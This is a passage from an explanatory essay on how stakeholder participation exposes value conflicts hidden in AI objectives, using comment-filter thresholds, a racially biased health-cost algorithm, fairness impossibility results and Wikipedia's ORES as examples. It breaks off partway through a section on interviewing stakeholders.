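# How stakeholder participation reveals value conflicts behind technical objectives in AI systems

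## Objectives, values and participation: the background

Stakeholder participation in artificial intelligence means giving the people who use, run or live with an AI system an organised way to influence what it does. It most directly concerns the system's objective, the quantity that engineers build or train it to maximise or minimise. An objective has to be a number, such as clicks, correct predictions or years of life gained, and people who agree that a system should "work well" often disagree about which number measures that. Whoever picks the number settles the disagreement, sometimes without knowing that it existed. Researchers have used interviews, votes, choices between pairs of cases and public deliberation to reveal these disagreements, for systems as different as Wikipedia's edit scoring and the allocation of donated kidneys.

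A comment filter is a useful example for learning the vocabulary because it is simple and familiar to most people. Websites that host discussions receive more comments than their moderators can read. Many therefore run each new comment through a model that scores it for abusiveness, and remove those with high scores.

### From labels to a threshold

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a model built to score comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. The researchers drew about 116,000 comments from a set of 63 million and paid people on a crowdsourcing site, known as annotators, to answer the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" At least ten annotators judged each comment. The researchers then had to combine these judgements into a single label, the answer attached to a training example. Combining many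 people's judgements into one result is called aggregation.

Annotators' votes were turned into labels in two ways. If seven out of ten annotators call a comment an attack, a majority label records "attack", while a label based on the share of votes records 0.7. The choice changes the target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most annotators would call a comment an attack, while one trained on shares estimates the fraction who would.

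The objective was a standard one called cross-entropy, which training makes as small as possible:

H(y, ŷ) = − Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here y is the label and ŷ the model's prediction, each divided between "attack" and "not an attack". For the comment that seven of ten annotators called an attack, if the label records the share, the formula is lowest when the model predicts 0.7. If the label records the majority verdict, the formula keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so the best prediction is near certainty even though three annotators disagreed. Wulczyn and colleagues found that share labels produced the better model, even for predicting the majority verdict.

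Wikipedia's community had asked for less toxic discussion, which does not appear in that formula. In a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, 54% of those who had experienced harassment said they participated less afterwards. The annotators' verdicts are a proxy for these concerns, a measurable substitute for what people care about.

The gap between a proxy and the real concern is easier to see in Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The service grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label for rudeness alone. The paper also cites an experiment in which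 removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so those posts had kept at least some readers on the feeds. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

Before a system can use scores to remove comments, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers who used Perspective API's scores, which run from 0 to 1, often set the threshold at a value such as 0.7 and often did not report it. A higher threshold tends to produce fewer false positives (harmless comments removed) and more false negatives (abusive comments left in place).

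### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure a filter's errors at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive comments that the filter flags.

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a more familiar measure, but it works badly here because abuse is rare. Annotators found attacks in only 0.9% of the random sample of Wikipedia comments. Google warns developers that when one class makes up 1% of cases, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. The invented figures below, for 10,000 comments of which 100 are abusive, show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out.

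| Setting | Abusive comments removed | Abusive comments left up | Harmless comments removed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0% |
| Low threshold | 90 | 10 | 50 | 99.4% | 64% | 90% |
| High threshold | 45 | 55 | 5 | 99.4% | 90% | 45% |

The low and high thresholds are equally accurate. Switching from the low to the high threshold leaves up 45 more harmless comments and 45 more abusive ones.

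The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue for interpreting it as precision and recall. In their analysis, each false positive interferes with somebody's freedom of expression and each false negative is a failure to act against discriminatory content, so a summary figure alone would obscure whether a platform removes too much or too little. They add that recall is expensive to measure. Somebody has to search for abuse among the comments the filter let through, and when abuse is rare, most of those comments contain none.

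Precision and recall also depend on human labels, since in practice a flag counts as correct when it matches the label people gave the comment. The annotators in the study by Wulczyn and colleagues reached 0.45 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That score is typical for this kind of work. Calculating precision and recall against the majority's labels means taking the majority's view as the truth. A filter can therefore do well on both measures while the people it affects still dispute what counts as abuse.

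### Stakeholders and values

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs or is affected by a system. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, separate direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without doing so. Their example is the computerised medical record, which designers have often shaped around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy. For a comment filter, moderators and commenters are direct stakeholders. A teacher insulted by strangers on a local news site she never visits is an indirect stakeholder, and the filter's false negatives may affect her more than they affect anyone who logs in. Because some designs affect nearly everyone, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected, and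 to large groups who are somewhat affected.

They define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that a definition this loose confuses people's preferences with moral values. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) later added a focus on ethics and morality. The broad definition causes few problems for a comment filter. Free expression and safety from harassment are plainly moral matters. A lively discussion perhaps isn't, but people who run forums care about it, and it affects where they set the threshold. More importantly, values are not facts. A complete count of a filter's errors would not determine how many wrongly removed comments are worth accepting to stop one attack.

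### Value tension, group conflict and factual disagreement

A value conflict arises when one objective cannot fully serve two values at once, and this can happen even when people agree on what they value. Suppose that everyone on a forum wants frank argument and also wants newcomers to feel safe. Whether they choose a low or a high moderation threshold, they lose some of what they all want. Such a conflict among shared values is a value tension. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, expected different groups around a Wikipedia scoring system to emphasise different values. They found tensions among values that the groups shared, but no obvious conflicts between the groups.

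In a group conflict, different groups prioritize different values. For example, some gay members of a forum may use among themselves a word that outsiders use as an insult, and care most about being able to talk in their own way. Other members may care most about never seeing the word. The example is realistic, since Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API disproportionately flags reclaimed slurs. Terminology varies, and Friedman and colleagues use "value tensions" for conflicts at every level, from those within one person to disputes between nations. The narrower terms are still worth distinguishing, because a tension calls for a balance that everyone can accept, while a group conflict also raises the question of who decides.

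A purely factual disagreement involves no values. For example, one moderator might read a comment as an insult, while another notices that the writer is quoting the insult to report it. They agree once both have read the whole thread.

It is hard to tell from labels alone whether annotators disagree because someone misread the text or because their judgments really differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (such as ambiguous wording), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the annotators themselves, and notes that these causes interact. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tries to separate misreading from real difference using HateXplain, a collection of posts in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. The paper treats these pairs as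 the clearest sign that people weigh the same evidence but apply different thresholds when choosing a label.

That seems right for many of those pairs, though two people can highlight the same words and read their tone differently. Across the whole set, the average overlap in highlights was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference well within chance. The highlights therefore explain little about why two people chose different labels, and finding out requires asking them.

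### Where the participatory methods come from

The practice of consulting stakeholders has two main sources. One is participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions that feared computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, describe how workers claimed a democratic right to shape the technology entering their workplaces rather than simply resisting it. Designers learned how the work was done, workers learned what the technology could do, and they considered alternatives together. The researchers wanted computers to be tools that skilled people controlled rather than systems they had to fit into.

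They also expected conflict. Many in the movement rejected the view that disputes inside an organisation are misunderstandings that better analysis and communication will clear up. Elmqvist and colleagues likewise hold that design cannot solve the conflicts that arise during it, though the design process has to handle them. Finding hidden value conflicts depends on this attitude, because a designer who assumes that everyone wants the same thing has no reason to look for them.

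Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, took the concern beyond the workplace to homes, schools and public spaces, and beyond participation and democracy to human values in general. It combines three kinds of investigation and repeats them as a project goes on:

- Conceptual investigations work out whom a technology affects, which values are involved and what those values mean.
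- Empirical investigations study the people concerned, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments.
- Technical investigations examine which values the technology's own features help or hinder. In a video link between offices, for instance, a sharp picture helps colleagues keep track of one another and a blurred one protects their privacy.

In one of the founding projects, researchers tested a large screen that gave office workers a live view of a nearby plaza in place of a window, and measured the workers' heart rates and performance on mental tasks. The project's conceptual work had also identified a second group, the people crossing the plaza, whom the camera filmed without their knowledge. The team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men said that the cameras worried them, which measuring the office workers' heart rates could not have revealed.

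Participatory design requires designers to share decision-making power with the people affected, while value sensitive design allows a designer to consult everybody and still decide alone. For AI systems, a participatory process is an organised way for stakeholders to influence what a system does beyond using it. A survey that the designers are free to ignore is a borderline case.

### When a process has exposed a hidden value conflict

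Stakeholder participation has exposed a hidden value conflict if the metric did not show the conflict, participants can name the values at stake, and the system's output would depend on which value takes priority. Most complaints that participants raise do not meet all three conditions.

The condition about the metric excludes many complaints. If users report that a comment filter misses misspelled insults, they have found a real fault, but recall already measures it as long as the annotators labelled those insults as abuse. By contrast, when the majority labels the reclaimed word as abusive, every removal of it counts as a success and raises both precision and recall, even though one group loses its way of speaking.

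People who dislike a result often need help naming the values behind their objection. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who objects to a video monitoring system at home. When asked why, the person says they are happy for their family to know that a visitor has come, but not who it is. This answer reveals a conflict between the family's reassurance and the person's privacy, which the objection alone did not. Of the three conditions, naming the values is the easiest to appear to meet, because participants can repeat the names of values they heard from the interviewer.

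Developers can check the condition about output directly by relabeling a sample of comments as each group would, or setting the threshold where each group wants it, and counting the comments that the filter then treats differently. Two groups might disagree about whether moderation exists to promote kindness or to keep order, yet remove exactly the same comments. In that case, developers don't have to settle the disagreement to choose the filter's objective.

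## How value choices enter a technical objective

Value choices can enter a system when people frame the problem, pick the target variable, or collect and merge the labels. They can also enter when people decide how bad each kind of error is, set the threshold, or weight multiple goals. The people making these choices are often trying to solve a different problem, such as missing data, and may not notice that they are favoring some values over others.

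### Framing the problem

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company they call CarCorp. One of them spent six months as a data scientist on the modelling team of CarCorp's parent company. CarCorp collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit scores or short credit histories, and sells those details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

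Staff disagreed about what made a sales lead high quality. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they defined quality as whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers have different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealers most likely to approve them.

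Few dealers, however, told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market research and word of mouth suggested that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, so the team followed its analysts' suggestion and defined a good lead as a person above that score. The models did little better than chance for scores near 500, and the company eventually halted the project.

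Each step had a sensible reason, but the steps changed whom the system would favour. Suppose a borrower has a score of 480 and one dealer would finance her. She is a good lead for that dealer in the matching version but a bad lead for everyone in the final one. No version measured whether the loan would be good for her. Passi and Barocas conclude that teams negotiate such formulations as they work and rarely have ethical considerations explicitly in mind.

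People sometimes object to the framing itself. Passi and Barocas also discuss American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship could pay one poor student's full tuition. If the university instead split it among four wealthier students who then paid the rest, it could bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model would make the university better at this, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks financial aid should go to students who need it.

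### Choosing the target variable

Once a team has settled on a problem, it needs an outcome to predict. An employer looking for good salespeople may want personable ones, but sales figures are easier to record, so the model predicts sales. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and predicts missed payments.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat this step as a problem of measurement, which social scientists have studied for a long time. Creditworthiness, teaching ability and health need are constructs, abstractions that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer them from observable proxies, which requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy, and they adapt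 a set of tests for finding such mismatches.

Some of the tests are simple. Repeated measurements should agree if the construct hasn't changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure based on his students' test results, and 96 the following year. Measurements should also agree with other trustworthy measures of the same thing, and they should predict related outcomes that weren't used to produce them. For instance, a measure of health need should predict how ill people are.

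*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) ran that last check on a commercial system that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. This care was meant for people with complex health needs and included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically for consideration, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors to consider for enrolment.

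The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. Among the 5% with the highest scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

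The explanation is the gap between needing care and receiving it. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention likely causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

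They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target variable. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
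| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was built to predict, so comparing their accuracy does not show which outcome to use. The differences in accuracy are also fairly small, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

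Part of this was a factual mistake, because medical records could disprove the belief that cost would identify the sickest patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues also call the choice of cost reasonable, because one purpose of these programmes is to save money. Someone who prioritises savings and someone who prioritises helping the sickest could accept every number in the table and still choose different rows. This is a value conflict as defined earlier. Neither the original cost metric nor patients revealed it. The researchers found it through unusually complete records, which few outsiders can get.

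Researchers disagree about whether standard measurement tests would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* maintains that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach count the case as a failure of predictive validity, because patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. These positions are close, since cost can pass as a measure of the care people use while failing as a measure of the care they need. The test result therefore depends on someone first specifying which of the two the system is supposed to measure.

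### Collecting and merging labels

Even when developers choose an outcome well, someone has to record it. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records include innocent people and omit crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Passi and Barocas describe arrests as a racially biased record of crime, and add that developers usually test a model on labels from the same source as its training labels. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model that reproduces this pattern will look accurate in the test.

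Timing can also distort a measure of income. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system calculated monthly income over a period that began when a person submitted a claim. According to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Jacobs and Wallach cite, someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so receive a smaller benefit. The payments were recorded correctly, but the choice of period meant that claimants bore the risk of irregular paydays.

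When labels come from human judgement, someone also has to combine the judgements, and a majority vote discards the minority's view. Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the issue. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's measurement questions to these judges.

### Pricing errors and setting the threshold

Suppose a comment filter gives each comment a probability p of being abusive, and these probabilities are right on average, so about 30% of comments scored 0.3 are abusive. Let c_FP be the penalty for removing a harmless comment and c_FN the penalty for leaving up an abusive one, with no penalty for correct decisions. The penalties express how bad each mistake is compared with the other.

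If the filter removes the comment, the removal is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If the filter leaves it up, that is a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are therefore:

Cost of removing = (1 − p) × c_FP

Cost of leaving up = p × c_FN

Removing is better when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

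Remove when p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

One moderator considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as missed abuse, so she weights the two errors 4 and 1. Her threshold for removing a comment is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. A second moderator holds the reverse view and has a threshold of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If a comment has a 0.5 probability of being abusive, the first moderator calculates an expected harm of 2 for removing it and 0.5 for leaving it up, so she leaves it up. The second calculates 0.5 for removing it and 2 for leaving it up, and removes it.

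Two moderators use the same model and agree about the probability that a comment is abusive, but the first removes comments scored above 0.8 and the second removes those scored above 0.2. They may still have the same accuracy. If 1,000 comments score between 0.2 and 0.8 and half of them are abusive, the first moderator leaves up 500 abusive comments and the second removes 500 harmless ones.

The rule can also be used to infer a value judgment from a threshold. A threshold t is optimal for someone who considers a false positive t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, and 0.9 treats a false positive as nine times as bad. If Perspective API's scores can be read as probabilities, the researchers who set its threshold at 0.7 were acting as if a false positive were about 2.3 times as bad as a false negative. Probably few of them had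 that ratio in mind.

If a model is trained on the share of annotators who labelled each comment abusive, a score of 0.5 may mean that everyone understands the comment and half of them don't mind it. Interpreting the score as a 50% chance of abuse ignores this possibility.

A single penalty per error also hides who is harmed. Wrongful removals harm commenters, while missed abuse mostly harms the people it targets. Removing a reclaimed word may hurt the people who use it far more than removing a duplicate joke hurts anybody.

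### Weighting several goals

Many systems pursue more than one goal, usually by adding the goals together with weights. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer of the health algorithm, the manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

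Such an index requires a decision about how much health counts against cost. The simplest version, with invented numbers, is:

Score = w × health need + (1 − w) × expected cost

Suppose that patient A scores 0.9 for health need and 0.5 for expected cost, while patient B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, B ranks first, by 0.75 to 0.70. A overtakes B once w, the weight on health need, exceeds about 0.57. If the programme has one place left, a small change in w decides who gets it, and better predictions of need or cost would not settle what w should be.

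A developer also has to put dollars and diagnoses on a common scale before adding them, for example by dividing each by its highest value. One patient with enormous bills would then shrink everyone else's cost score, and cost would have less influence on most comparisons even though the weight w had stayed the same.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Weights can at least produce a compromise between goals. Some measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, whatever the weights. To see why, let p now stand for the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome really occurs. PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the system misses, so 1 − FNR is recall. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags anyway. The four are linked:

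FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting each group of people as a share of the whole. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR). By the definition of precision (PPV), there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives for every true positive, so multiplying the two gives the share of false positives. Dividing that by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

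A hypothetical tool predicts rearrest for two groups of 1,000 defendants each, with a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both. Police later rearrest half of group A and a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

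Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who are rearrested. But among people who will not be rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ and the tool produces some false positives, no adjustment can make all three measures equal while the tool still correctly flags anyone. Raising group A's threshold would lower its false positive rate, but the tool would then miss more of the people in that group who are later rearrested.

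Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in a 2017 paper on recidivism prediction. A year earlier, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores with no threshold applied. They considered three conditions. Among people with a given score, the share who have the outcome should match that score in each group. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't.

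A short argument shows the conflict. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. If scores match real frequencies, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This rearranges to y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x). If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the scores predict every case perfectly. No risk score does that in practice, so a developer whose groups have different base rates has to give up at least one condition.

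Whether to give up equally predictive scores or equal error rates depends on whose complaint matters most. A judge may want a high score to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not have reoffended is likely to care about the false positive rate. Both complaints appeared in the dispute over COMPAS, where the news organisation ProPublica objected to unequal error rates and the vendor replied that its scores were equally predictive for Black and White defendants.

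The base rate can itself be disputed. For COMPAS it is a rate of rearrest, so part of the difference between groups may reflect policing. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus raise a related objection about loans. Among people who would repay, a lender might approve the same share of disabled and non-disabled applicants. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them can repay, and the measure does not account for that.

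Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about what fairness means. They warn that putting these disputes in mathematical form makes them less accessible to the people most likely to be affected. In the Blog of the APA's *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, the philosopher Ricky Mouser thinks that researchers often adopt a fairness metric because popular papers used it, and that metrics then become "sites of imagined moral consensus". The impossibility results make that consensus harder to imagine, since anyone who knows them has to explain which measure they chose to give up.

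### The argument from inductive risk

The threshold rule seems to let modellers stay out of such disputes. Since the probability depends on evidence and the costs depend on values, a modeller could report the probability and let somebody else supply the costs. Philosophers of science debated this division of labour in the 1950s.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk. Inductive risk is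 why c_FP and c_FN affect the decision in the threshold rule.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices made earlier in a study. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour risks exaggerating the danger, and counting none risks missing it. An annotator deciding how to label a borderline comment faces much the same choice.

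Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to those who must act. This is useful in practice because one finding may inform decisions with different stakes. A children's forum and a site for political debate, for example, can apply different thresholds to the same abuse scores. If the modeller supplied only the labels "abusive" and "not abusive", at least one of them would get a threshold that suited it badly.

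Rudner had already considered whether scientists could report a probability instead of accepting a hypothesis. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5, so the problem returns. This answer is not very convincing, since one can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a further claim about it. Douglas's point about earlier choices is harder to avoid. By the time a study produces a probability, people have already classified the slides or labelled the comments. They could attach a probability to each of those judgements too, but a long study contains far too many to do this for all of them.

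For machine learning, Jeffrey's advice is right about thresholds but doesn't go far enough. Developers should publish scores where they can and let the people responsible for a decision state how bad each kind of error would be. But someone must still choose what the score predicts. A modeller who followed Jeffrey perfectly could have given hospitals honest predictions of cost, including margins of error, and Black patients would still have needed to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

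Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, separates this last problem from inductive risk. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" when the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Psychologists may define well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as functioning well, and choosing among these means taking a view of what is good for people. The claim would still depend on that view if the evidence were overwhelming and nobody faced any inductive risk. "This patient has high health needs" depends on a value judgement in the same way.

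### Neutrality relative to an agreed aim

The best defence of neutral metrics is that, although choosing an aim involves values, whether a metric tracks an agreed aim is a factual question. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a similar distinction in 1961. A scientist who calls an animal anaemic may be reporting that it meets an agreed definition, without judging whether its condition is bad. Nagel called this characterising and contrasted it with appraising, in which the scientist endorses the ideal behind the term.

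This defence applies to much ordinary engineering. If a forum has decided what counts as abuse and how bad each kind of error is, its developers can compare two filters without deciding those questions again. A study of commuting can be neutral in the same way if it reports an effect on life satisfaction and makes no claim about well-being.

Optum, the company behind the health algorithm, defended it in a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, welcoming the researchers' confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost". A spokesman said in Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* that the tool showed no racial bias when used to predict costs, and that one health system had used it incorrectly. Ziad Obermeyer agreed about the cost predictions but not about the misuse. "Everyone knew it was a cost predictor", he wrote, and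 everyone was "very obviously using it to predict risk".

Both of them can be right about the model, so the defence is weaker in practice than in principle. It holds only while the metric is used for its original purpose, and people tend to find other uses for a number that is easy to produce and already available. Once a hospital uses cost to decide who gets a nurse, the model's neutrality relative to cost does little for a patient.

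Setting a technical objective also requires an agreement, and some people may have had no part in it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates the question of whether an objective matches somebody's goals from the question of whose goals it should match. On this account, a system can perform almost perfectly for one group and still fail others. CarCorp's staff all agreed that a good lead brings a dealer business, but the people applying for loans had not been asked.

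### Alexandrova's account of objectivity

Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims belong in science and can be objective even if value judgements cannot be removed from their measures, provided that researchers handle their value presuppositions properly. She proposes three rules: uncover the value presuppositions in methods and measures, check whether they are invariant to disagreement, and consult the relevant parties.

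The health algorithm shows how the rules might apply to an objective. Its objective presupposes that patients with the highest future costs should get extra care first. The second rule resembles the earlier check on whether a system's output depends on which value takes priority. The algorithm's output does, because the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the model predicted chronic conditions instead of costs. The developers therefore needed to discuss the choice with patients, doctors and those paying for the programme. The commuting claim might not depend on which value takes priority, if long commutes made people less happy, less satisfied and less able to function.

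This check saves effort because nobody has to consult the public about every presupposition, but it depends on someone thinking of the alternatives to compare. The hospital's data could show what happens when a developer replaces cost with chronic conditions, but not that some patients might rank pain or the ability to work above either. The second and third rules are therefore hard to apply strictly in order, and some consultation probably has to come first.

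In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) develop the third rule by setting out what researchers can do with a concept like well-being, which is both descriptive and evaluative. Researchers can turn it into a technical term and drop the evaluation, as Nagel's approach suggests. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it. Or they can make it through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the political process, especially for public policy, because a measure that guides policy can be used to rearrange people's lives.

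Alexandrova and Fabian set a fairly demanding standard for participation. Some economists defend life satisfaction surveys as democratic because respondents judge their own lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction represents their idea of well-being, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 can measure it. The same objection applies to a hospital that surveys patients about their symptoms after deciding to rank the patients by cost.

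Their alternative is co-production, in which researchers and stakeholders design the measure together. They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a conception of "thriving". The resulting measures are supposed to combine the values of everyone involved with technical and practical constraints. The project supports the claim that co-production is feasible, but it is weaker evidence about systems whose stakeholders have opposing interests, such as patients competing for the same nurse.

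Alexandrova and Fabian suggest adding legitimacy through a political requirement, as an extra layer of security on top of the familiar scientific process. A 2025 reply, *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that this compromise fails. It is at least difficult in practice. If each hospital's patients defined health need for themselves, the definitions might suit them well, but an insurer could no longer compare hospitals. Patients who wanted their own definition would then disagree with patients who wanted a fair share of a national budget about whether to use a common measure at all.

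## Interviews and workshops: the Wikipedia edit-scoring system

Researchers usually start consulting stakeholders by interviewing them individually or holding workshops, and then work out which values lie behind what they said. One of the more thorough examples for an AI system concerns ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits by how likely they are to be damaging.

That study uses value-sensitive algorithm design, which Haiyi Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2018. As Smith and colleagues describe it, developers learn stakeholders' values early, use them to make particular design choices, and judge the result by its acceptability and wider effects as well as its accuracy. Developers ordinarily tend not to assess acceptability or wider effects. Northeastern University's *VSD in Practice* lists the usual measures of success, such as predictive accuracy, clicks and app installations, and says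 they are valuable because they are quantifiable. But people can reject even an accurate system. Smith and colleagues give the example of St Paul, Minnesota, where public bodies agreed, without consulting residents, to use students' data to predict which children were at high risk of delinquency. They dropped the plan after an outcry.

### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Researchers begin by listing the direct and indirect stakeholders, and revise the list after meeting some of them. One person can belong to several groups. Friedman and colleagues mention an urban planner who uses a simulation of land use and transport and also lives in the area it covers. Interviewers can ask the same person to answer from more than one role. In a study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, participants answered as the parent of a teenager who uses the app, and then as the parent of a teenager whose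 friend's parent uses it. Someone who likes monitoring her own child may feel differently about another family's app picking up that child's movements.

Friedman and colleagues advise writing down the designers' own values separately from the project's. The simulation's designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat economic development and other concerns even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to check that it was keeping the promise.

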